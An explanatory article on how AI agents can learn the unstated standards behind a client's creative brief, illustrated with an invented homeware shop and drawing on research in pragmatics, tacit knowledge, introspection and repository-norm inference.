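# How AI agents can learn the standards a client leaves out of a creative brief

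## What a creative brief leaves out, and why

A creative brief is a client's written or spoken instructions for a piece of commissioned work, such as an advertisement, a set of product pictures or a page of copy. It usually covers the product, format, tone and deadline. Clients also judge the result by unstated standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls much the same thing "background desiderata". A designer who has worked for one client for years has learned many of these standards. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a job over many steps with little supervision, starts without that history.

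Take an invented client, a small homeware shop that orders 40 product images with captions every month from an AI agent. For March the owner writes:

> We have 40 new products, listed in the attachment. Each needs one square image and one caption of at most 20 words. The images should be bright, natural and uncluttered, and the captions should be friendly, with no hard sell. They're for the website, Instagram and the trade catalogue. We need them by the 25th, please.

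This brief is underspecified because countless sets of images would satisfy its wording, but the owner would accept only some of them. The brief omits the following five standards, each for a different reason, but the owner's side will apply them in March.

- The picture must show the product as it ships, with the same glaze, the same handle and no lid if the pot comes without one. The owner finds this too obvious to mention. A photographer with the pot on the table could hardly get it wrong, but an image generator can.
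- The light falls from the left. The owner has never thought about this and will notice it only when someone breaks it, when one picture with light from the right sits in the middle of the web page and looks off.
- A scene should look lived in without looking messy. The owner can sort pictures into right and wrong at a glance but cannot describe where the line runs. A standard that a client can apply but cannot fully put into words is a tacit standard.
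- The shop is selling children's tableware for the first time, and it should either match the other products or have a brighter look of its own. The owner has not yet decided which, and expects to know on seeing the pictures.
- Captions may joke on Instagram but not in the trade catalogue, because the owner's business partner approves the catalogue and strikes out jokes. Standards can differ by product, by channel or by approver, and "friendly" covers all of them with one word.

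### What a question could uncover

The owner can quickly tell the agent whether the pots ship with lids or whether jokes may go in the trade catalogue, but the agent has to think to ask. "Is there anything else I should know?" won't bring up the lids, because it doesn't occur to the owner that the agent needs to be told about them. The agent also has to put the question about jokes to the right person, since the owner may have only a rough idea of what the partner dislikes.

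If the agent asked about the children's tableware, it would learn that the owner has no answer yet. It could then send two versions of one plate before making the whole range. But it should not press for a decision, because an owner who feels obliged to answer may make something up and drop it when the pictures arrive.

Asking in words works worst for the light and the lived-in scenes. The owner will have nothing to say about the light unless the agent has already noticed the pattern and asks about it directly. The owner will readily describe the scenes as "warm" or "lived in", but the agent will learn little from those words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked, people know more than they can tell. The agent therefore has to use pictures to elicit what the owner wants in both cases.

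### Why people leave things out

Leaving things out is normal in cooperative talk. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. His maxim of quantity, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), is to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. In Grice's example, one person mentions being low on petrol and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The listener assumes the station is open, because the reply would otherwise be pointless. The shop owner relies on the same habit when leaving out of the brief that pots without lids should appear without lids. Most human suppliers would find such an instruction odd, or a little insulting.

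Grice also had a maxim against saying things without enough evidence, which can conflict with the maxim of quantity. The two conflict in the case of the children's tableware, because the agent needs an instruction that the owner doesn't yet have grounds to give. Grice's account doesn't cover the light from the left, because it deals with things a speaker could have said but chose to leave to the listener.

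How much a speaker can safely leave out depends on what the speaker and listener already share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this common ground, meaning mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. On their account, people aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, rather than perfect understanding, and they try to minimize the total work both of them do to get there. Often it takes less work to say something rough and let the listener help repair it than to word it properly at the start. By that reasoning, a short brief is a sensible choice for a busy client, who can treat the first delivery as part of the briefing. The pictures the agent delivers are much better evidence that it has understood than a reply of "Got it", and if the agent is fast and cheap, the client loses little by waiting for them.

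Two experiments measured how much a shared history helps people communicate. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners and gave each student the same 12 abstract figures. One student in each pair, the director, told the other how to arrange the figures in a set order, and each pair did this six times. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last.

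Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, then gave directors a new partner. Directors who had come down to 8 words per figure with their first partner went back up to 30 with a newcomer who knew nothing of the earlier rounds. The directors' own practice helped a little with the first descriptions and hardly at all after that. Overhearing the entire first conversation without seeing the figures did not help newcomers, and directors used 46 words per figure with them. Directors used 23 with newcomers who had followed both the talk and the figures over a video link, and 15 with those who had sat beside the director throughout.

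A shop that changes suppliers is in the director's position. If it gives the new agent last year's emails without the pictures they discuss, the agent is in roughly the same position as the eavesdroppers. Emails and pictures together should help it much more. The comparison is limited because the students were identifying figures, not judging anyone's taste. They also knew their partner was new and lengthened their descriptions without being asked. A shop owner typing into the same kind of text box as last month may not do that, and has little way of telling what the agent has kept from earlier jobs.

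### Tacit requirements in software

Software developers have the same problem with their customers. Requirements engineering, the field that studies how to find out what a system has to do, uses "tacit knowledge" for anything the customer knows and does not pass on, whatever the reason, which is broader than "tacit standard" above. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a short conference paper, lists four reasons. Customers may hold something back because they see an advantage in doing so, they may not realise its value, they may try to explain it and fail, or they may not realise that they know it. None of the homeware shop's five omissions is of the first kind, but clients who commission work do sometimes hold back information on purpose, such as the most they would pay.

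Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, work with a framework by Gervasi and colleagues that asks four things about any piece of information. Is it relevant to the project? Can the person call it to mind (is it "accessible")? Could the person express it? Did the person in fact say it? The lids pass the first three tests and fail only the last. The lived-in look fails at expression, and the light fails earlier, because the owner cannot call it to mind. The framework then sorts relevant information by who is aware of it:

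| Class | Meaning | In the homeware shop |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The client has passed it on successfully | Captions have 20 words at most |
| Known unknown | The client has not said it, but the agent knows or suspects that the client has it | Which products go in the trade catalogue |
| Unknown known | The client has it, and the agent does not suspect that it exists | No lids on pots that ship without them |
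| Unknown unknown | Neither side has it | The look of the children's tableware, until someone raises it |

Ferrari and colleagues drew their examples from 34 practice interviews in which one analyst questioned people who had ideas for new software. An art historian who wanted a system to help attribute paintings did not think it relevant to mention that many of the photographs the system would need exist only on paper. The analyst found this out by wrongly assuming that all the photographs were digital and asking whether the files were JPGs or TIFFs.

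The analyst marked 232 passages as ambiguous. Ferrari and colleagues count 96% of those in interviews with experts from other fields, and 91% of those in interviews with software engineers, as leading to something the customer had not yet passed on. They warn against generalising from these figures because they built the categories from the same interviews. Still, a moment of confusion is a good time to ask a question. A wrong reading that causes no confusion is worse. Suppose the owner means daylight by "natural" and the agent takes it to mean linen and bare wood. The agent then has no reason to ask, and Ferrari and colleagues conclude that an analyst in this position cannot find the mistake during the interview unless a later ambiguity exposes it.

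Even thorough questioning misses things. In *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues studied DNV, a company that certifies ships, while it was building new software for its surveyors. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and ran user tests every two or three months. The researchers then followed seven surveyors at work and saw that they relied on gut feeling and made decisions on the go. They also talked problems over by phone and ignored the chat function the developers had designed for this. In interviews, the surveyors had given a simpler and tidier account of the job.

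Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, compared techniques by the kinds of knowledge each can uncover. For unknown knowns, they recommend open-ended interview questions and expect observation and worked scenarios to uncover some by chance. They see only limited potential in workshops and prototypes. The low rating for prototypes may not apply to pictures, which a client can judge in a second or two without learning to use anything.

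### How good briefs are in practice

Marketers rate their briefs much more highly than agencies do. McEleny (2021) reported the first results of a survey by the consultancy BetterBriefs. It covered more than 1,700 marketers and agency staff from over 70 countries, according to *One third of marketing budgets could be wasted*, published by the IPA, a British advertising trade body. In the survey, 80% of marketers thought they wrote good briefs, but only 10% of creative agencies agreed. Campaign Canada reported that 78% of marketers believed their briefs gave clear strategic direction, compared with 5% of agency staff. A newer survey of 1,034 people in 54 countries found almost the same gap, 79% against 6%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *79% marketers feel good about writing briefs, only 6% of agencies agree* (2025).

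These are opinions, and agencies have an obvious reason to blame the brief when work goes badly. BetterBriefs also earns money by training people to write briefs, and the surveys concern marketing in general, not monthly product pictures. The figures do show that the people who write briefs and those who work from them disagree, and that the writers mostly do not see a problem.

IPA's *How has AI impacted the brief?* recalls that 60% of marketers in the 2021 survey admitted to using the creative process to clarify their strategy. The owner who will decide about the children's tableware on seeing it is therefore not unusual. In the 2025 survey, only 15% of marketers and 23% of agencies said they always use the brief when they evaluate ideas, according to BetterBriefs' *New global marketing study reveals creative industry's hidden challenges*. Just 10% of respondents agreed that people always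 evaluate ideas against clearly defined criteria. An agent that met every line of a brief could still fail with many of these clients.

A longer brief can still leave out the client's standards. Daniel Hinde, who runs a small London branding agency, told Creative Bloq that most briefs from startups now come from a chatbot and request everything from packaging to a retail strategy for what may be a one-person company. That is one agency's experience, but it is plausible because chatbots can fill in what briefs usually contain but have no access to what a particular founder will like.

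### What recurring work changes

After a year of monthly work for the homeware shop, the agent has made 480 images with captions, and the client has responded to each. Some became approved work, meaning the client accepted and used them. Others drew a correction, which can be an edit, a comment or a rejection. A few dozen approved pictures show the light coming from the left, a standard the owner could not have reported. A pot with a lid it should not have comes back with a one-line comment. Once the owner picks a look for the children's tableware, that look becomes an ordinary standard. The rule about jokes is harder to recover, because the agent will see it only if it has stored the channel and the approver with each caption.

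As this evidence builds up, the brief can shrink. In the 1986 experiment, 18% of figures in the first round needed only one simple description and an "okay", and by the sixth round 84% did. The number of words fell most between the first and second rounds. The shop's brief may likewise shrink to "same as last month, list attached", which is enough for a supplier who remembers last month. To understand such a brief, an agent needs a client record, which is a stored and revisable account of one client's standards, with the evidence for each.

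The evidence varies in strength. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who lets the conversation continue signals that they have understood, but may have misunderstood. Similarly, an owner who publishes all 40 pictures without comment may have looked closely at only ten.

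## How much of a standard can be put into words

Suppose the owner of the homeware shop wanted to write a style guide so complete that the agent never had to guess. Philosophers have long doubted that this is possible. Recent measurements on written work suggest that words can convey more of a shared taste than those doubts imply. But psychologists have found that people often misreport what their judgments are based on, so the owner would be a poor choice to write the guide alone.

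### Why a written rule needs a knowledgeable reader

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi remarked that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was that people can pick a face out of a crowd without being able to say how. He also held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, finds this needlessly mysterious and prefers the plainer claim that marks on a page mean nothing until someone interprets them.

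A complete style guide is hard to write. "Leave some space around the product" helps only a reader who already knows roughly how much space is usual in product pictures. The client can add a percentage, but then has to explain how it applies to a tall vase, and then to a set of six bowls. Adding rules may not make readers agree more, either. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but extra rules did not.

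*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could describe but has not, perhaps because it is secret or because they did not realize the other person needed it. The standard about pots without lids belongs here, since the owner could state it in a second. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, and hardly arises for an agent that makes pictures and captions. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, as the rules of a language do, and people acquire it by living among others who have it.

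Collins thinks nobody will be able to spell out collective tacit knowledge in the foreseeable future. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The shop's lived-in scenes require the same kind of judgment. A few crumbs on a breadboard make a scene look lived in, but a few more make it look messy. How many crumbs are acceptable depends partly on what homeware pictures look like these days, which the owner has absorbed from other shops and magazines.

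Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from dealing with each other, not that the knowledge belongs to the group. The objection matters less to the shop, because the owner learned the standard from other people whether Turner or Collins is right. Collins also accepts that tacit knowledge can later become explicit, which leaves open how much of a taste words can capture at present.

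### Measuring the describable share

Spangher and colleagues put a number on this for seven fields. They gathered 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments and set 42 prediction tasks. Nobody rated anything for the study. The judgments are decisions that people had already made, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or which jokes Reddit users voted up. Spangher and colleagues treat each preference as a sum:

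> preference = what a program can check + what words can describe + shared preference that remains + noise and personal preference

They then train three models for each task. The first uses only programs, which might count the tests that a code change breaks. The second adds criteria written in words, and a judge model, which grades work in place of a person, scores every text on each criterion. For short stories, the strongest criteria include "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" and a rhythm that holds when someone reads the story aloud. The third, the full model, is a small language model trained on the texts themselves, with the criteria scores attached, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has named.

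To compare the models, Spangher and colleagues use a score called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other one. A coin toss scores 0.5, so the describable share is:

> (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

In predicting votes on stories in a Reddit forum, programs scored 0.609, written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Relative to a chance score of 0.5, written criteria therefore account for 57% (0.165 / 0.292) of what the full model can predict.

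A longer search for criteria might close the gap. Four automated methods did the searching. One of them shows a language model some texts with their outcomes, asks what might predict the outcomes, and later comes back with the examples it got wrong. To estimate what the search missed, Spangher and colleagues borrow capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. If nearly every fish in a new catch already carries a tag, few untagged fish are left in the lake. Let G be the improvement in AUC from the last round of searching, and μ the share of that round's proposals that were new. The undiscovered criteria should then add at most about:

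> G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added 0.010 to the score and 40% of its proposals were new, the criteria not yet found would add at most about 0.007. This estimate assumes that a search finds the more valuable criteria first, with a separate allowance for a rare valuable one that turns up late. To check the bound, Spangher and colleagues cut their own searches short at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within it every time. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve flattens at 0.668. In five other tasks the bound exceeds 0.05, so a longer search could still narrow those gaps.

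Only 28 of the tasks have all the scores that the comparison needs. Applying the formula to the scores that Spangher and colleagues publish for them gives these shares:

| Field | Tasks | Median describable share | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72% to nearly 100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74% to 95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68% to 95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85% to 88% |
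| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68% to 96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27% to 100% |
| Academic peer review | 3 | 61% | 58% to 64% |

Written criteria recover a surprisingly large share of the shared preference in humour. The paper's introduction gives a range of 61–85% for humour, fiction and peer review, but its detailed results put humour at the top of that range. Votes on Reddit jokes also come out at about 85%, and one of the strongest criteria there is misdirection followed by a reveal. Programs alone recover only about 30% in humour, so a model or a person has to read the jokes. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the judge model can apply a criterion such as "likely to go viral" because it was trained on so much text. How complete a style guide is therefore depends on what its reader already knows.

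These criteria came from searching through thousands of past decisions. A high share means that suitable words exist, though the people who made the decisions might never have found them. For example, the owner could not have reported the light from the left, but four words are enough to describe it once somebody notices it.

The lowest figure, 27%, is for posts removed by moderators of four forums for longer writing, and it comes partly from combining the forums. Written criteria scored 0.606 on the four together and 0.837 on the books forum alone. A shop that wrote one set of caption rules for both Instagram and the trade catalogue would blur its standards in the same way. But splitting a task doesn't always help. When Spangher and colleagues fitted separate criteria to subgroups of the Reddit stories, the gap stayed the same.

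To see what the written criteria missed, two people read 50 texts per task that scored high under the full model but not under the criteria. They most often noted clear writing or a twist, and sometimes novelty, which is hard to put in a guide because it depends on what else people have seen. The standards behind lists picked by experts were the easiest to describe, and those behind popular votes the hardest. The gap between the full model and the written criteria tended to grow with the number of people judging, which fits Collins's account of knowledge held by groups. Spangher and colleagues suggest that experts who must defend their picks lean towards criteria they can state.

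The gaps are less certain than they look in the table. A model trained on whole texts can learn things unrelated to quality, such as when someone posted a joke. After a statistical correction for such features, the full model beat the written criteria in only 3 of 13 tasks. Spangher and colleagues argue that this correction is too harsh, because longer stories may also be better, but they do not treat the gap for paper acceptance as settled. Some gaps may instead be too small, because the full model was still improving with more data on those tasks. Further improvement would lower the describable share.

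### Choosing by written criteria alone

Even a small gap can matter when an agent uses a guide to choose between candidates. In 16 tasks, people had chosen among several texts written for the same purpose, such as answers to one question. In 13 of those tasks, the full model's top-ranked text matched the people's choice more often than the written criteria's did. When their predictions differed, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the written criteria about which papers other researchers would cite, and 1.5 times as often about votes on stories.

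Spangher and colleagues then had language models write 18 responses to each prompt and added the human ones. The full model's top-ranked response landed, on average, at about the 70th percentile of the written-criteria ranking. The top-ranked response by the written criteria landed at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Choosing by overall taste therefore lost less on the written criteria than choosing by the written criteria lost on overall taste.

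For one prompt about a necromancer, the written criteria favoured a scene full of dialogue, which got top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue, which got top marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. No person judged these generated stories. Spangher and colleagues did not train a model on the criteria, so the loss they measured comes only from using the criteria to select stories. Training a model towards a checklist could plausibly increase that loss, but this has not yet been shown.

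The percentages don't carry over to a homeware shop. The study covers text, and it leaves two cartoon-caption tasks out of its averages because the models could not see the cartoons. It also measures the shared taste of whole fields and treats personal preference as noise. If only this owner likes a slightly crooked spoon in every picture, that preference would count as noise in the study, but the agent has to learn it. One client's standards could be easier to describe than a field's, since fewer people are judging. They could also be harder to find, because a client leaves hundreds of decisions to search through, compared with tens of thousands for a field.

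### Why clients misreport their own reasons

The agent could ask the owner to explain each rejection and build the guide from the answers, but those answers may miss the real reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly all of them denied it. In another study, 378 shoppers choosing among four different nightgowns showed a similar preference for those on the right.

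People also say they were influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the extract's impact. Students who read the version without the passage predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their reactions with general theories about cause and effect, which an onlooker could apply equally well.

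In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were chosen to prompt particular answers later. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of expected answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

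On this account, people correctly report the cause of their reaction when it is both noticeable and plausible. A lid shown on a pot that ships without one meets both conditions. The direction of the light is easy to overlook, so an owner put off by it may say that the picture looks cluttered, and the agent will then remove props that the owner liked.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Philosophers and psychologists have since questioned how widely their conclusion applies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stocking study mistakes what introspection is supposed to reveal. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the wider evidence that unconscious processes drive decisions fails to replicate, according to *Balancing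 the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of their 2023 book. The agent can still use the owner's explanations if it checks them against the pictures before turning them into rules.

### How giving reasons can change the choice

Asking for reasons may also alter the judgment the agent is trying to learn. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who only rated the jams. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some first analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices further from expert opinion than a control group. Wilson and Schooler propose that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute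 makes the options seem more alike. A long questionnaire about each product picture could likewise make the pictures seem more alike.

Agreement with experts is a doubtful measure of a good choice, because people may reasonably like a different jam from the one experts prefer. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and measure people's own satisfaction instead. Their study is also closer to the shop's problem because it concerns pictures. They showed 43 women students a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the other wrote about their studies. All of them then rated the posters and took one home. Of those who gave no reasons, 95% took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who gave reasons.

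About 25 days later, Wilson and colleagues reached 40 of the students by phone. They asked each student whether she still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much she liked it now, and what price she would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied. They suggest that people asked for reasons choose by whatever is easy to put into words, such as a joke in a caption, and that their usual taste returns after a few weeks. The shop's pictures stay on its website for months, so the agent needs to learn the owner's usual taste.

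The poster study is small, but other work points the same way. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, report five experiments in which deliberating made people's preferences less consistent. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* suggests that deliberation does harm when a first feeling is a good guide. It is a good guide for a poster, which only has to please its owner. A product picture must also be accurate, so the owner should check it carefully. Experience may also protect people from the harm. Wilson and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of knowledgeable people. An owner who has approved product pictures for ten years may be more like the knowledgeable people.

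Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, criticize this whole line of research. They argue that asking for reasons may bring new considerations into the judgment, which would not show that people had misunderstood their original reasons. In either case, the agent's question has changed the answer, so the agent should get the owner's quick verdict on a picture before asking for reasons.

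### Preferences that form during the choice

Sometimes the owner has no settled standard to report. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people learn their own preferences partly the way they learn other people's, by observing choices and making sense of them. In one experiment it describes, participants picked their favourite jam, the experimenters secretly switched it, and participants then justified a choice they had not made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes the same trick with photographs of faces. It also reports that people come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, although some researchers dispute this.

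Suppose the owner is choosing between two plates for the children's tableware on a busy afternoon and picks the brighter one, perhaps because it was on the right. By the time the range is out, the owner may have come to prefer the bright look and have a good explanation for it, and the agent should then follow that preference. But recording the explanation in a guide on the first day as a long-held principle, and applying it to the saucepans, would have gone well beyond the evidence.

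### What the shop's guide could hold

Three of the standards missing from the March brief would fit easily into a guide. "Show each product as it ships" and "light from the left" take a line each, although the agent will probably have to discover the lighting rule itself. The rule about jokes needs one line for Instagram and another for the trade catalogue, and it needs to name the partner as the person who decides.

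For the lived-in scenes, the guide could specify one or two things in use and nothing dirty. The agent could follow that rule and still produce a picture the owner dislikes, so the entry also needs approved pictures and a few that only just failed. The guide should list the look of the children's tableware as "undecided" until the owner has picked one.

Nobody writing a guide will foresee every clash between its entries. For example, one entry may require a jug's pattern to be visible while another rules out light from the right, which is the only light that shows the pattern. The writer also can't know when the linen napkin that looked fresh in March will become tiresome, since that depends on pictures published later. Given 20 candidates, the agent can use the guide to reject those with the wrong lids or dark corners, and then compare the rest with pictures the owner has already approved.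 It shouldn't pick the best one by counting how many entries each candidate meets.

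## Inferring standards from work the client has approved

An agent can learn a standard that the homeware shop's owner has never noticed, such as the light from the left, only from past work. A folder of past images includes drafts and experiments as well as pictures the owner used, and many of the features the good pictures share are common to homeware pictures in general. The agent has to pick out the approved work, describe it, and work out which patterns are specific to this client. It then has to look for counterexamples, decide where each rule applies, and test the rule on pictures it did not use to infer it.

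### Finding the work the client really approved

A shared folder can contain work that nobody has approved, and an agent may not recognize the difference. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company, all of whom had an AI agent in their group chats and shared files. The agent treated every file as equally current. It cited old or speculative notes in discussions "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. When two versions of a document differed, it often reported a contradiction, and one team's developers lost part of a morning to its comments. It also shared a link to an unfinished poster that its maker had left in the team folder.

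The interviewers asked people to recall particular incidents, so the study gives no error rates. But an agent could make the same mistake with a shop's folder, since a file called "mug_final_2" may be the version the owner turned down. The agent should match files against the live website, the Instagram account and the printed catalogue, and note the date, channel and approver for each. It should leave out mood boards and pictures saved from other shops, and keep rejected pictures separately for comparison. A picture the owner picked for the home page is better evidence than one of 40 that went online without comment.

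### Describing what the pictures share

The agent should then describe every picture under the same headings, such as light, background, camera height, crop and props. *Salvation Lies Within* (2026) uses a similar step to copy the style of a set of reference images. A model that handles both pictures and text fills in a structured record of the rendering practices the images share. The model must leave out subjects, props and scenes, which should prevent a style learned from pictures of mugs from adding a mug to every new picture. A separate program measures colour and brightness, because words describe overall tone unreliably.

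Leaving out props works for lighting and colour, but the shop's lived-in look depends on crumbs and half-folded napkins, so the agent needs a second list for those.

The more features an agent checks, the more of them the approved pictures will share by coincidence. If it checks 100 features, each of which appears in half of all homeware pictures, then on average one or two will appear in all six approved pictures by luck (100 / 2⁶ ≈ 1.6). The agent should therefore start by assigning a low probability to any particular rule.

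### Telling a client's standard from a habit of the trade

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the pictures should raise that belief. Let the agent begin with a 10% belief that the shop has a standard of light from the left. If the standard exists, 98% of approved pictures should follow it, which allows for the odd exception. If it doesn't, left light should turn up about as often as it does in the trade generally, which is the ordinary rate. All six approved pictures have light from the left. With an ordinary rate of 50%, the sum is:

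> standard: 0.10 × 0.98⁶ = 0.0886
>
> no standard: 0.90 × 0.50⁶ = 0.0141
>
> belief in the standard: 0.0886 / (0.0886 + 0.0141) = 86%

If the ordinary rate is 80%, the second line becomes 0.90 × 0.80⁶ = 0.236, and belief reaches only 27%, even though the client and the six pictures are the same.

Lighting from the left is a widespread habit. Sedgewick, Weiers and colleagues (2015), in *The thinker*, cite a count by Sun and Perona in which 77% of 225 paintings were lit from the left, and mention similar findings for advertisements. Carbon and Pastukhov (2018), in *Reliable Top-Left Light Convention Starts With Early Renaissance*, studied 10,000 artworks and found that light from the top left was a robust convention in Western painting until 1900. According to *Lighting direction and visual field modulate perceived intensity of illumination*, most photographs share it. But when Sedgewick and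 colleagues asked 39 students to light virtual sculptures, the students chose a light on the right 58% of the time. None of these figures is for homeware, so the agent should do its own count on a few hundred pictures from similar shops.

The table shows how much depends on that count.

| Ordinary rate of left light | Belief after six left-lit pictures | Unbroken run needed to pass 85% |
|---|---|---|
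| 50% | 86% | 6 pictures |
| 77%, as in the paintings | 32% | 17 pictures |
| 80% | 27% | 20 pictures |
| 95% | 12% | 127 pictures |

The last row matters when the agent made the approved pictures itself. If its image generator puts the light on the left 95% of the time, most of the approved pictures will be lit from the left even if the owner doesn't care where the light comes from. The rejected pictures are then more useful. Suppose 24 of last year's 480 pictures were lit from the right, and the owner rejected 15 of those but only one in ten of the others. That would be strong evidence that the owner wants light from the left, provided the 15 had no other fault in common.

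Exceptions strongly affect this calculation. When 80% of pictures would be lit from the left anyway, an approved picture has a 2% chance of being lit from the right if the standard exists and a 20% chance if it doesn't. One right-lit picture therefore divides the odds that the standard exists by ten, which cancels the evidence from about 11 left-lit pictures.

The calculation also assumes each picture is separate evidence. If a photographer took all six in one afternoon beside the same window, the six are closer to one observation. One observation would raise belief from 10% to only 18%, even at an ordinary rate of 50%.

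An agent learns little about a client from habits that are common in the trade. Nearly every shop shows its products in focus and in believable colours, so the agent learns nothing about this client from seeing it done. The agent should still do the same, because most clients expect it.

### How RepoNorm handles counterexamples and scope

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that infers a software project's unwritten standards from its repository, meaning its stored files and their history. In one example, a coding agent added a feature to Jinja, a Python tool that fills in templates. The agent's work passed all 171 functional tests, but it left out a changelog entry that the project's contribution guide requires and the task description had not mentioned. A client can similarly send back a picture that meets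 every line of the brief.

RepoNorm collects rules from written guides and also infers rules that nobody wrote down. Jinja's "filters", small functions that transform data, show how the inference works:

1. A language model reads the code in small pieces and notes what each piece does. The filter "first" returns the first item in a list, and "random" returns any item. Given an empty list, both return a special "undefined" value that the user can configure.
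2. The model proposes a rule, that every filter which turns a list into a single value does the same with an empty list.
3. RepoNorm lists all the functions in the file where the rule might apply. Listing them first stops it from looking only at examples that fit.
4. The model labels each function it inspects as support, a counterexample, outside the rule or unclear. Five filters support the rule ("first", "last", "random", "min" and "max"). Two contradict it, since "sum" normally returns zero for an empty list and "join" returns empty text.
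5. RepoNorm may narrow the rule once at this stage. The new version covers only filters that select an item from the list, so "sum" and "join" no longer fall under it. RepoNorm then repeats the check.
6. A final check gathers the evidence again, consults the project's history if a specific question remains, and marks the rule as accepted, rejected or in need of review. It can also make one further revision, which has to pass the checks again.

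RepoNorm does not count "min" and "max" as independent support for a rule, because they share code. Pictures from one photo shoot should not count as independent support either. Version history alone can neither establish nor overturn a rule, so RepoNorm rejects a convention found only in old versions. It also limits revisions, because an agent could otherwise keep any rule by adding exceptions until only the cases that fit it were left.

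Suppose the agent notices a few funny captions and proposes that the shop likes jokes. It then lists all the approved captions and finds that many have no jokes, including all those in the trade catalogue. It narrows the rule to Instagram and checks again. If the captions without jokes had been spread across every channel and product, the agent should have dropped the rule.

### How well RepoNorm works

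He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 coding tasks from six Python projects, using three lightweight models. For each task, they measured the share of applicable conventions that the finished code followed. The table gives the averages for conventions that the task description left out, and for accompanying work such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

| Coding model | Left out of the task: without RepoNorm | Left out of the task: with RepoNorm | Accompanying work: without RepoNorm | Accompanying work: with RepoNorm |
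|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52% | 61% | 34% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 50% | 56% | 32% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

General documentation of the same projects, written by another AI system, did not consistently improve these figures. Similarly, a long description of a client's brand may help an agent less than a few rules that specify when they apply.

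The gains look smaller on a stricter measure. Even with RepoNorm, the best model passed every functional test and followed every applicable convention in only 8% of tasks. This measure fits the shop's situation better, because an owner may reject a picture over one missed standard.

The rules were usually right but far from complete. In a sample of 300, a judge model rated 86% correct in every detail, and two people who rechecked part of the samples mostly agreed with it. But the accepted rules fully covered only 22% of the 160 conventions that mattered for the tasks. When a second model reviewed the doubtful candidate rules and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 53% and accuracy fell to 75%.

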